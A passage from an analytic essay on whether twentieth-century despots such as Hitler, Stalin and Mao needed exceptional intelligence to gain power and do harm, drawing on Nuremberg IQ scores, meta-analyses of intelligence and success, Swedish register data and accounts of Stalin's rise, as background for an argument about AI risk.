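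Historians have drawn very different portraits of Hitler from such facts, some of which Coolidge and colleagues collect. One writer described him as an evil genius whose personal will caused the Holocaust, while the historian A. J. P. Taylor saw him as a fanatic but also a conventional and highly effective statesman. Henry Murray, a psychologist who profiled Hitler for American intelligence in 1943, thought his mental powers had been declining since November 1942. Coolidge and colleagues also asked 19 academics who had published on Hitler to complete a 225-item questionnaire describing him between the ages of 18 and 43, and five did. The questionnaire measures disorders of personality and thinking, and the results include no estimate of his intelligence.

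Stalin was more studious. The son of a cobbler, he did very well at his church school in Georgia, published poems in a Georgian newspaper as a teenager and won a place at the seminary in Tiflis, which he left without a degree. Geoffrey Roberts, who wrote a book about Stalin's library, estimates that it held about 25,000 books, pamphlets and periodicals, many with Stalin's notes in the margins. Stalin worked late into the night on enormous quantities of documents. He often impressed foreign visitors. Alan Brooke, the head of the British army, watched him negotiate at Tehran in 1943 and admired his grasp of strategy.

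Stalin's rival Leon Trotsky, a brilliant writer and speaker who had built the Red Army, regarded him as a mediocrity. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, a post that let him place his supporters throughout the organisation. He allied himself with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin. By the end of 1940, Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin had been executed after show trials, and an assassin had killed Trotsky. Trotsky would quite possibly have scored higher than Stalin on an IQ test, but he still lost the struggle for power.

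Stalin made enormous errors while in power. In 1937 and 1938 he purged his army, including three of its five marshals, while Germany was rearming. In the spring of 1941 his intelligence services and the British repeatedly warned him that Germany was about to attack. He took the warnings for provocations, wrote an obscenity on one report five days before the invasion, and left his front-line forces unprepared.

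Mao trained as a teacher and then worked as a library assistant at Peking University. He read Chinese history all his life, wrote classical Chinese poetry and often worked through the night, which exhausted his staff. In the 1920s and 1930s he argued that a Chinese revolution should rely on the peasants and surround the cities from the countryside. Moscow and most of the Communist Party's leaders preferred to focus on the cities, where the party lost much of its membership. Chen Duxiu, the party's first leader, had been a dean at Peking University when Mao was a library assistant there, but Mao eventually ruled China.

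The Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched in 1958, was a catastrophic misjudgement. He wanted China to overtake Britain in steel production, and peasants melted down tools and cooking pots in backyard furnaces that produced mostly useless metal. Farmers had to plant seedlings so close together that the plants choked each other. A campaign to kill sparrows because they eat grain also removed a bird that eats insects. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the results in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued the policies. Most estimates of deaths from the resulting famine are between 15 and 45 million.

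Such errors are weaker evidence about intelligence than one might expect. British and American officials also thought in June 1941 that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and Stalin had some reason to doubt that Hitler would open a second front before finishing with Britain. Mao's officials sent him invented harvest figures. When Göring explained to Kelley why he had always agreed with Hitler, he asked Kelley to show him a "no-man" in Germany who was not six feet underground. A ruler whom people are afraid to contradict will make worse decisions than an equally able person who hears bad news.

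All three men were exceptionally good at political struggle, which counts as goal-achieving ability, and there is decent evidence that each had a strong memory or read widely. But this evidence doesn't measure how well they reasoned. None of them left work in science, philosophy or law that would mark him as a first-rate abstract thinker, though Stalin and Mao both wanted to be seen as theorists and had millions of copies of their writings printed.

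The famine in China also complicates the idea that intelligence makes a malicious agent more dangerous. A more perceptive Mao might have abandoned the Great Leap in 1959, which would have saved millions of lives. Hitler's state, by contrast, murdered the Jews deliberately and with a great deal of competent administration. Rulers can do great harm by achieving their goals or by bungling them, and they need power in either case.

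Pol Pot is a better candidate for a destructive ruler of ordinary intelligence. His government in Cambodia caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people from 1975 to 1979, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population. As a young man he went to Paris to study radio electronics, repeatedly failed his examinations and lost his scholarship. Even he is not a clear example, because he had won that scholarship when very few Cambodians went abroad to study, and he spent much of his time in Paris on communist politics.

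### Estimating IQ from biographies

Some psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of historical figures instead of relying on impressions, using a method called historiometry. The most famous example is a 1926 study by Catharine Cox, which estimated the intelligence of 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850. Cox and her colleagues gathered whatever biographers had recorded about each person's early life, such as when they learned to read, what they wrote and how they did at school. Raters then compared these achievements with what an average child can do at each age.

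The estimates use the old formula for IQ, which divides mental age by actual age and multiplies by 100. A five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a mental age of 10 and an IQ of 200. John Stuart Mill, who began Greek at three, was near the top, at about 190. The group averaged about 135 for childhood and 145 for youth. Soldiers had the lowest averages of any profession, at about 115 for childhood and 125 for youth. Napoleon, the closest thing to a modern despot in the sample, was estimated at roughly 140.

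Dean Simonton extended the approach to later rulers, publishing IQ estimates for 42 American presidents in 2006. Cox had covered only a few of them, so Simonton estimated the rest statistically from other people's ratings of the presidents' personalities and brilliance. All 42 came out above average. John Quincy Adams was highest, at about 170, and Ulysses Grant was at or near the bottom, at around 120 to 130 depending on the version of the estimate.

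Raters estimated these figures from biographical records, not tests. They started by assuming average ability and raised the estimate when they found evidence of something better, so people whose childhoods left few records got low numbers. The physicist Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son, received about 105 for childhood and 150 for youth, presumably because his biographers knew more about him as a young man. Cox saw the problem and added a correction that raised the estimates, but it could not make up for the missing records.

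The method is also circular, which makes it nearly useless for the question about despots. Biographers choose people who became important and look for early signs of that importance in their childhoods. If a rater then treats those signs, or the later achievements, as evidence of intelligence, successful rulers will look intelligent whatever role intelligence played in their success. Most of their failed rivals have no biographies to compare with theirs.

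Dictators' intelligence is harder to estimate from biographies than presidents'. Stalin and Mao controlled what their countrymen could publish about them, and the official accounts portrayed both as prodigies. Exiles and defeated rivals had good reason to portray them as fools. A rater using Cox's method would probably score Hitler lower for leaving school and failing to get into art school, and Stalin higher for his school marks and teenage poems. The difference might be real, or it might only reflect Stalin's willingness to please his teachers. Cox's sample ends too early to include any of the three, and the IQ scores for them that circulate online aren't based on any test.

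### How much of the premise survives

The claim that the despots were not geniuses is defensible. None of the men tested at Nuremberg reached an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 500 reaches the highest score, Schacht's 143. Nothing in the biographies of Hitler, Stalin and Mao requires genius to explain.

The best available data count against the premise that these rulers had ordinary intelligence. The only systematic test scores from the top of such a regime average 128, and nine of the 21 men tested scored at least 130. If 130 is the threshold for exceptional intelligence, almost half of them were exceptional. The scores might be somewhat inflated, and the despot himself was not tested. But biographers' accounts of the three despots' memories and reading give no reason to place them below their subordinates. Studies of ordinary careers are the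 place to look for how intelligent anyone at the top of a large state is likely to be.

The argument about AI requires only cases in which great harm did not depend on extraordinary intelligence, so it can drop the stronger wording. The table supplies two such cases. Sauckel scored 118 and Kaltenbrunner 113, which are common scores among teachers, engineers and shopkeepers, and each man helped to ruin or end the lives of millions. But both took over positions in a state that other people had built and that Hitler already controlled. Their cases are good evidence that a person of moderately high ability can use enormous power destructively, but they show little about how much ability it takes to acquire that power from nothing.

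## How well does intelligence predict success at reaching goals?

The most useful evidence on the second premise comes from studies that tested people when they were young and measured their success years later. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) includes a 2007 meta-analysis that averages the results of such studies. The 65 samples with intelligence scores came from Western countries, mostly the United States, and at least three years passed between the test and the measurement of success.

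In many samples, people were too early in their careers for a useful measure of success. Strenze's best estimates therefore use only samples with an average age below 19 at the intelligence test and above 29 when researchers measured success. The table gives these estimates beside his figures for two other predictors, parents' social status and school grades.

| Outcome | People in the best intelligence studies | r with intelligence | r with parents' status | r with school grades |
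|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 26,504 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Occupation | 43,304 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Income | 29,152 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Intelligence thus accounts for about 31% of the variance in education, 20% in occupational status and 5% in income. The word "weakly" in the premise fits income but not education. Income is hard to predict from anything, though, and intelligence is one of the better predictors. The best single predictor that Strenze lists is level of education, which has a correlation of 0.29 with income, compared with 0.10 for extraversion and 0.07 for conscientiousness.

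The correlation between intelligence and income also depends on age. It is almost zero (0.01) between ages 20 and 24, probably because many of the most able people are still studying. It rises to 0.31 in the late thirties and then falls to about 0.24.

In Strenze's separate analysis of 4,907 Americans in their early thirties, occupational class was related to both IQ and family background. Children of unskilled and farm workers, the lowest class, had an average IQ of 106 if they had risen to the highest class and 89 if they had stayed in their fathers' class. Children of fathers in the highest class averaged 118 if they had stayed there and 106, the same as the first group's risers, if they had fallen to the lowest.

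These findings don't prove that ability causes success. Well-off parents might raise both their children's test scores and their incomes, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole link. Parental status predicts success no better than IQ does, and other studies that Strenze reviews find that IQ still predicts success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. Test scores might also help people succeed directly, because institutions use them to select people. American colleges, for instance, have long used entrance exams that correlate strongly with IQ. This would help to explain why the figure for education is so high, and it makes that figure a poor guide to power, which people can seize in a coup without passing an entrance exam.

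### Correcting for measurement error and range restriction

Strenze's figures are higher than the correlations in the original studies, because he corrected them for measurement error. Someone who slept badly before the test gets a score that is too low, and someone else misremembers last year's income. Random mistakes like these blur a relationship and pull its correlation towards zero. The correction is:

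corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. When people take an IQ test twice, a few months apart, their scores correlate at about 0.83, and Strenze also uses 0.83 for self-reported income. The average observed correlation between intelligence and income in his best studies was 0.19, and dividing it by 0.83 gives 0.23. This corrects for measurement error but doesn't remove the effect of luck. For example, an engineer who loses her job in a recession has a low income even if it is measured perfectly.

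Range restriction is a different problem. Suppose ability and performance correlate at 0.5 among all the applicants for a job, and the employer hires the half with the higher test scores. The standard deviation of scores among those hired is only 60% of what it was among the applicants. A researcher who studies just the employees will find a correlation of about 0.33, since the people who would have shown what low ability does to performance are missing. To undo the effect, researchers use this formula:

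corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.5. The formula works only if the researcher knows U, which usually requires the scores of people the employer turned away. Strenze avoided the problem by leaving out samples with a very narrow range, such as Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, which admitted only those with an IQ above 135.

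### The dispute over job performance

For years the standard figure for the correlation between ability and performance at work was 0.51, which the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Nearly half of that figure came from statistical corrections. In the underlying studies, the US Employment Service gave workers an ability test and asked supervisors to rate them. The average observed correlation, for jobs of medium complexity, was 0.28. Hunter raised this to 0.36 by assuming that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. He then raised it to 0.51 by assuming that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees.

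Sackett, Zhang and colleagues disputed the last step in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and in the others employers never saw the scores. Employers must have hired by some other method, such as an interview, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that it correlates with the test. If the correlation were 0.5 and the employer hired 30% of applicants, the standard deviation of scores would shrink by 10%. Hunter's figure implies that it shrank by a third, which would require nearly every firm to use a method that correlated at 0.9 or more with the test and to reject almost all applicants. In 264 later studies of the same kind, the standard deviation was only 6% smaller.

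Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction for range restriction. They combined the American results for jobs of every complexity with European and British ones and got a correlation of 0.31. Sackett then led a meta-analysis limited to studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023). Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections.

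Other specialists think these figures are too low. In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that earlier meta-analyses underestimated the correlation by about 25%, because they used a formula that assumes people were selected directly on the test, when most selection was indirect. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) disputes the assumption that studies of current employees have little range restriction. Critics also object to averaging simple jobs with complex ones, where ability seems to matter more. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) agree that there has been overcorrection, but attribute it to researchers using the spread of scores in national norms instead of the narrower spread among recent local applicants.

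Sackett's argument against the figure of 1.5 is convincing. But his 0.31 measures how well a test predicts which applicants will be good workers, and the premise is about people in general. Few people with low scores apply to be engineers, so a correlation among applicants understates how much ability matters for doing the job. Errors in the test also lower the correlation. Employers have to accept those errors, but the premise is about ability itself, so the figure should be corrected for them. Dividing 0.31 by the square root of 0.83 does this and gives 0.34. Even if the correlation were 0.51, as Schmidt and Hunter estimated, 74% of the variance in performance would be due to other things.

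### Leaders, chief executives and politicians

Leadership is closer to power than ordinary work. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. They concluded that the relationship is considerably weaker than researchers had believed. Strenze breaks some of their results down by type of success: intelligence correlates at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group and at 0.33 with the group's productivity, though the second figure comes from only 14 samples.

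The correlation was stronger when studies relied on other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence instead of a test. This may be partly because people assume that whoever is in charge is clever. Anyone who judges a despot's intelligence from the memories of his staff faces the same problem.

One explanation for the weak link, which the Mendoza School of Business attributes to Judge and his co-authors, is that leaders need several qualities at once, such as the intelligence to make good decisions and the dominance to win others over. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that a stupid person could do the job. For example, if only people in the top tenth for each of intelligence, dominance and stamina could become leaders, and the three traits were unrelated, one person in 1,000 would qualify. Every leader would be highly intelligent, but because 99% of highly intelligent people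 would not qualify, the correlation between being in the top tenth for intelligence and being a leader would be only about 0.09.

Sweden has better data on people in high positions, because for decades it tested nearly all young men for military service. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer matched the results for more than a million men with records of who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. When the researchers combined cognitive ability with height and a psychologist's rating of traits like emotional stability and initiative, the median chief executive was in the top 5%. For every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive.

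*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) used records for all of Sweden's municipal politicians and found that, on average, they were significantly more intelligent than the people they represented and scored higher for leadership. Economists had worried that politics attracts less able people, who give up less by leaving their ordinary jobs. The politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, so a privileged childhood cannot be the whole explanation. Swedish councillors need votes and the support of party colleagues, and cannot use secret police to hold power, so the study is good evidence about selection in a peaceful democracy but much weaker evidence about dictators like Stalin.

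### What happens at the very top

If intelligence stopped mattering above some level, averages for the whole population would hide it. To look for such a level, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men, taken at 18 or 19, with their wages between the ages of 35 and 45. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed level, at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern for job prestige was similar but weaker. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

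Keuschnigg and colleagues think that family resources or luck explain extreme success more than ability does (Fortune, 2023), but their data don't establish this. Men who earn very high wages may differ from other well-paid men in persistence, charm or willingness to work 80 hours a week, which IQ tests don't measure. The University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges that the study covered only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden.

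The relationship between ability and earnings varies by country. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö examined more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway, in a paper printed in June 2025. Cowen (2024), in *IQ matters more at the very top*, quotes their summary. Men in the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored only about half a standard deviation higher than men in the bottom 1%. Ability rose fastest near the top, where the Swedish curve went flat. Some high scorers earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had very low scores. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* describes the Finnish data as largely comparable with the Swedish, so differences in record-keeping are not an obvious explanation for the contrast.

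The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They disagree about how intelligence changes with income between well-paid and extremely well-paid men, but both put the top 1% of earners roughly one standard deviation above the middle in intelligence. The average top earner in Sweden and its neighbours has an IQ well below 130.

Researchers who follow exceptionally gifted children usually find no point at which extra ability stops predicting more success. The best-known project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, began in the United States in 1971. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students about four years older, because an ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate the top 1% from the top 0.01%. A test that can't separate them can make it look as if extra ability stops being useful. Participants in the top quarter of the top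 1% later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, and more of them had very high incomes. Of 320 participants who had scored at the level of about one child in 10,000, about 44% held doctorates by the age of 38.

These findings are strong evidence that differences in ability still matter among very able people. However, most of the achievements, such as patents, are in research and the professions, where solving abstract problems is a larger part of the work than it is in raising an army. Children who take a difficult exam four years early also tend to have ambitious parents and teachers, although this is true of both the top and the bottom quarter.

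### Pay and rank as stand-ins for goals

The premise is about whether people reach their own goals, but hardly any of these studies asked people what their goals were. They used income, occupation or a supervisor's rating instead. Strenze defends this because people broadly agree on what is desirable, and most people would accept more money. But the mathematician Grigori Perelman turned down a million-dollar prize in 2010. Judged by income, he would count as a moderate failure, although he had achieved one of the most difficult goals in his field.

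If very intelligent people often prefer interesting work to well-paid work, income understates how useful intelligence is. Education probably overstates it, because schools reward the same skills that IQ tests measure. Pay also changes for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm uses Swedish test records to show that wages in finance rose sharply even though the people working there became no more talented. A supervisor's rating is even less closely tied to the worker's own goals, since it measures how well the worker serves the employer's goals.

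Happiness comes closer to what people want for themselves, but its average correlation with intelligence in Strenze's review is just 0.05, from 19 samples with 2,546 people. This doesn't mean that intelligent people fail at what they attempt, because they may set harder goals or get used to whatever they achieve. For someone who wants power over others, success in negotiation might be a better proxy. Its correlation with intelligence is 0.07, but that comes from only five samples with 862 people, and the stakes were presumably not life and death.

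A single IQ score may also miss abilities that matter in particular careers. *More than general intelligence* examined how people with different mental abilities sort into occupations. Occupations differed most in their workers' general intelligence, but among men they differed about 80% as much in technical ability. A study that uses only an overall score will therefore understate what a person's full set of mental abilities contributes.

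Pay and rank are reasonable measures of career success but poor measures of success in life as a whole. Rank is more relevant than pay to the argument about despots, because a high position often includes authority. Nobody has measured the correlation between intelligence and power itself, but the evidence on rank and leadership suggests a correlation between 0.2 and 0.5, probably in the lower half of that range for leadership.

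### The expected IQ of a very powerful person

Even a weak correlation can put able people at the top, because the top is so far from the average. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that IQ and power both follow bell curves and that a straight line describes how one changes with the other, with the same scatter everywhere. Statisticians call this a bivariate normal distribution. The average IQ of people at a given level of power is then:

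expected IQ = 100 + 15 × r × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a person's power exceeds the average. It is about 5.2 for someone who ranks 1 in 10 million, a level that about five people reach in a country of 50 million. If r is 0.2, that person's expected IQ is 100 + 15 × 0.2 × 5.2, or about 116. If r is 0.5, the expected IQ is 139.

| r | Expected IQ at 1 in 10 million for power | Range for about two thirds of such people | Chance of an IQ above 130 |
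|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 116 | 101 to 130 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 123 | 109 to 138 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 139 | 126 to 152 | 76% |

If intelligence and power had a correlation of 0.2, intelligence would explain only 4% of the variance in power, but the most powerful people would be about seven times as likely as anyone else to have an IQ above 130. About one in seven of them would have a below-average IQ. If the correlation were 0.5, a ruler of below-average intelligence would be extremely rare.

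Conversely, for someone who ranks 1 in 10 million for intelligence, the same formula predicts power r × 5.2 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.2, that is just inside the top 15% of the population. If r is 0.5, it is inside the top 0.5%, where a successful lawyer or the owner of a medium-sized company might be. At either value of r, the most intelligent person in a country is very unlikely to be its leader.

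A weak correlation between intelligence and power is therefore compatible with rulers who are well above average in intelligence and with physicists who have no power. Patel is right that the cleverest people don't run the world, but this would be true even if intelligence helped people considerably in gaining power. Nor does the Nuremberg defendants' average IQ of 128 contradict the second premise. If they ranked around 1 in 10 million for power, a correlation of about 0.36 would predict that average.

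The model's estimates are least certain for the most powerful people, where accuracy matters most. If the Swedish plateau also applied to power, these people would have an average IQ of about 115, whatever the correlation was in the rest of the population. If the Finnish and Norwegian pattern applied, they would score higher than a straight line predicts. The model already appears to underestimate IQ among top earners. With r at 0.23, it predicts an average of 109 for the top 1%, while the registers from all three countries put it closer to 115. The model also treats power as one quantity that people everywhere acquire in the same way, although winning an election, inheriting a throne and surviving a purge probably depend on different abilities.

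The formula also gives the average intelligence of people who already have power, which is easy to confuse with the intelligence they needed to get it.

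## What gave despots the power to do so much harm?

High intelligence is far more common than supreme power, so despots must have had something much rarer than intelligence. Part of it was their character, and part was a state they could take over.

### Callousness, ambition and self-control

Althaus and Baumann describe the character of despots with four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

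- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for power or money, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

Althaus and Baumann see these traits in Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved to watch a film of the hanging of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944. Not all of these stories are reliable. Speer wanted to distance himself from Hitler, and the evidence that Mao enjoyed watching torture comes from a biography that many historians of China distrust. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that historians may notice more signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

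Successions are better evidence that character matters, because a different person takes over the same state. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. Nikita Khrushchev, who soon became the most powerful of them, shared Stalin's ideology and had helped carry out his purges, but he caused far less harm once in charge. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, so the timing was a matter of chance. They found that economic growth often changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. Growth is very different from mass murder, but their result supports the idea that a ruler's personal qualities matter most when nobody can stop him.

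Callous people are dangerous because they lack the pity and guilt that would restrain them, and they need not hate their victims. Reinhard Heydrich joined the SS in 1931, after the navy had dismissed him, largely because his fiancée was a committed Nazi and thought it a good opportunity. He seems to have been more cold and ambitious than vengeful. In January 1942 he chaired the Wannsee conference, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, and he discussed the murder as if it were a problem of allocating labour.

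Someone who is callous but doesn't want power may only cheat their neighbours. A hunger for status makes people seek positions where they can do more harm. Boldness, the capacity to stay calm under threat, also matters because most people who try to seize power probably end up in prison or dead. Few people are bold enough to take that risk, and those who succeed come mainly from this group.

Planning and persistence are just as important. One part of the standard checklist for psychopathy covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another covers impulsiveness, quick anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first part and low on the second. Impulsive psychopaths tend to get caught and patient ones may never be assessed by a psychologist, so research on prisoners is a poor guide to the people who might take over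 a country.

Malice is fairly common. More than 37,000 people answered a questionnaire by the psychologist Morten Moshagen and his colleagues, and nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with a statement is much easier than hurting someone, but every country probably has plenty of people with cruel wishes.

### Are malevolent people unusually intelligent?

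*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because they can avoid the consequences. It also tested the opposite "compensatory" hypothesis, that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the correlations of intelligence with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were between -0.05 and 0.03, too close to zero to support either hypothesis.

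*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021) covered 143 studies, including many of criminal offenders, whom O'Boyle and colleagues had mostly left out. The correlation with intelligence was -0.08 for psychopathy and 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism. Among the traits that make up psychopathy, impulsiveness and criminality were negatively correlated with intelligence, while superficial charm and grandiosity were unrelated to it. With a correlation of -0.08, people with an IQ of 130 would be only 0.16 standard deviations less psychopathic than average, a difference too small to notice in daily life.

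Other results are less consistent. Michels also pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies and found a correlation of -0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence. Within most of the studies it was only about -0.1, so the pooled figure may partly reflect differences between the groups. In a sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tests and studies online, found correlations with intelligence of -0.20 for narcissism and -0.24 for sadism, but almost none for Machiavellianism. By contrast, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a newer meta-analysis that links Machiavellianism with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

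None of this supports the idea that evil people are usually geniuses. However, researchers have tested mainly students, employees and prisoners, and never a group of dictators. A clever manipulator can also lie on a questionnaire.

If malevolence and intelligence are unrelated, a country of 50 million would have more than 11,000 people who are among its most malevolent 1% and have an IQ above 130. Almost none of them does harm on a national scale, so this combination is far too common to explain despots.

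Intelligence seems to have little effect on how kind or cruel people are. It probably enables a malevolent person to do more harm, because intelligence helps people reach positions where they can hurt others. This is an inference from studies of ordinary careers. Michels points out that researchers have not yet studied whether intelligence changes what people with dark traits achieve.

### Is there a minimum level of intelligence?

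Some people who worry about malevolent leaders accept that a despot need not be a genius, but argue that a person below a certain level of intelligence poses no serious risk, however malevolent. No study has found where that level might be. The lowest IQ score among the 21 men tested at Nuremberg was Streicher's 106, but that sample is too small to establish a minimum.

The formula for the expected IQ of powerful people predicts a gradual decline instead of a sharp cutoff. If intelligence and power have a correlation of 0.2, about one in 50 of the people who rank 1 in 10 million for power would have an IQ below 85, compared with about one in six in the general population. If the correlation is 0.3, the figure is about one in 270. People with low scores would be so rare at the top that a historian might easily conclude there was a strict minimum IQ.

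The formula applies to people who compete for power, but some despots inherit it. Althaus and Baumann write that a hereditary monarch is exactly as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, and roughly the same should be true of intelligence. Jean-Claude Duvalier was 19, and had been a poor student, when he inherited the dictatorship of Haiti from his father in 1971. He left much of the governing to his mother and his father's ministers. Hundreds of political prisoners died in his jails before he fell from power in 1986.

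If there is a threshold, it applies mainly to gaining power. A ruler who inherits a police force must be able to give orders and keep the loyalty of the people who carry them out, but advisers can supply much of the other ability needed. A threshold is also more plausible for despots than for malevolent people in general, because killing one person takes far less ability than winning control of a state.

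### War, weak governments and willing subordinates

Hitler's intelligence cannot have changed much between 1928 and 1932, but his party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% to 37.3%. In those four years the Great Depression put about six million Germans out of work. Governments without a majority in parliament ruled by emergency decree, and many voters still resented the defeat of 1918 and the peace terms that followed. The Nazis also became better organised, but their leader and most of their ideas were the same as in 1928.

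Stalin and Mao also owed their opportunities to collapsing governments. The First World War brought down the Russian tsar in 1917, and the provisional government that replaced him lasted about eight months. In China, the Communist Party had roughly 40,000 members when Japan began its full-scale invasion in 1937. By 1945 it had about 1.2 million, and the war had exhausted the Nationalist government, which had once nearly destroyed the party.

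Disorder particularly helps malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann argue that where the rule of law has broken down, people reluctant to murder or betray others are at a considerable disadvantage. Frightened people may also want a leader who will be ruthless towards their enemies. But a crisis doesn't always produce a despot. In 1932, amid mass unemployment, American voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, who governed within a constitution that most Americans still accepted.

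Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. They focus on personality partly because so many people already work against such ideologies. They also think the two are hard to separate, since malevolent people are drawn to violent ideologies and can make them worse, as Stalin and Mao did with communism.

A despot also needs people who will carry out orders. In July 1937 the Soviet leadership approved regional quotas totalling about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Regional officials asked for higher quotas. Panels of three officials sentenced people without a proper trial, and the police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 under this and other orders. Setting a quota took little ingenuity, but Stalin could not have killed so many people without a large organisation that obeyed him.

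Such an organisation can outlast the person who runs it. Agents trained in Britain fatally wounded Heydrich in Prague in 1942. In January 1943 Kaltenbrunner, who later scored 113 on an IQ test at Nuremberg, took over his post as head of the security police, and the murder of the Jews continued.

### Stalin's rise through the party secretariat

Stalin's career helps separate skill, office and luck because few despots started with less. *Stalin's Revolutionary Career Before 1917* portrays him as a committed provincial organiser with no famous exploits and little influence on the Bolsheviks' ideas. In 1905 he wrote an article against rival socialists that Lenin praised in print, and in 1912 Lenin brought him onto the party's Central Committee. Writing useful articles and making himself valuable to Lenin took skill, but it was luck that Lenin's small faction was ruling Russia less than six years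 later.

The office that made Stalin powerful became available because Yakov Sverdlov died in 1919 at the age of 33. According to *General Secretary*, an encyclopedia entry, Lenin had given Sverdlov, who had a phenomenal memory, the post of party secretary. Archontology's *USSR*, a list of office-holders, names seven secretaries between Sverdlov's death and Stalin's appointment. Few people today remember any of them except Vyacheslav Molotov, who became Stalin's deputy. None of them became dictator, so the office was not enough by itself. The comparison is imperfect, because Lenin was well enough to lead the party for most of that time, and the secretariat grew from 30 staff in 1919 to about 600 in 1921.

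Stalin became general secretary on 3 April 1922. The new post was supposed to bring order to the party's administration, supervise its staff and enforce its decisions. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* calls him a natural choice because he was a tough and efficient organiser. Siegelbaum points out in *Lenin's Succession* that the secretariat was not particularly prestigious at the time, which may be why more brilliant men did not fight for the job.

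Lenin's illness saved Stalin's career. Lenin had his first stroke in May 1922. In notes dictated the following winter, he called Stalin too rude for the office of general secretary and recommended removing him. A healthy Lenin could probably have done it. But another stroke in March 1923 left him unable to speak, and he died in January 1924.

By the time the Central Committee heard Lenin's notes in May 1924, Stalin had allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev, who feared Trotsky more than they feared him. The three men sidetracked the notes at the party congress that month. The alliance was a skilful move, but it worked only because Zinoviev and Kamenev misjudged which rival was more dangerous. Stalin was also lucky that Lenin had criticised Trotsky in the same notes, and that Trotsky had joined the Bolsheviks only in 1917, so he could not easily pose as Lenin's most loyal follower.

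Trotsky lost his main military post in January 1925. The alliance against him soon broke up, and by 1928 Stalin had turned on all of his former allies. Stalin had also found an effective slogan, "socialism in one country", which made Trotsky seem to doubt that the Soviet Union could succeed by itself.

Historians disagree about how much Stalin's office contributed to these victories. *Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) describes the usual explanation as a "circular flow of power", in which Stalin appointed local party secretaries and protected their jobs, and they voted for him at party congresses in return. Siegelbaum gives a similar account, in which Stalin brought trusted supporters into the central apparatus and tightened his control over provincial appointments.

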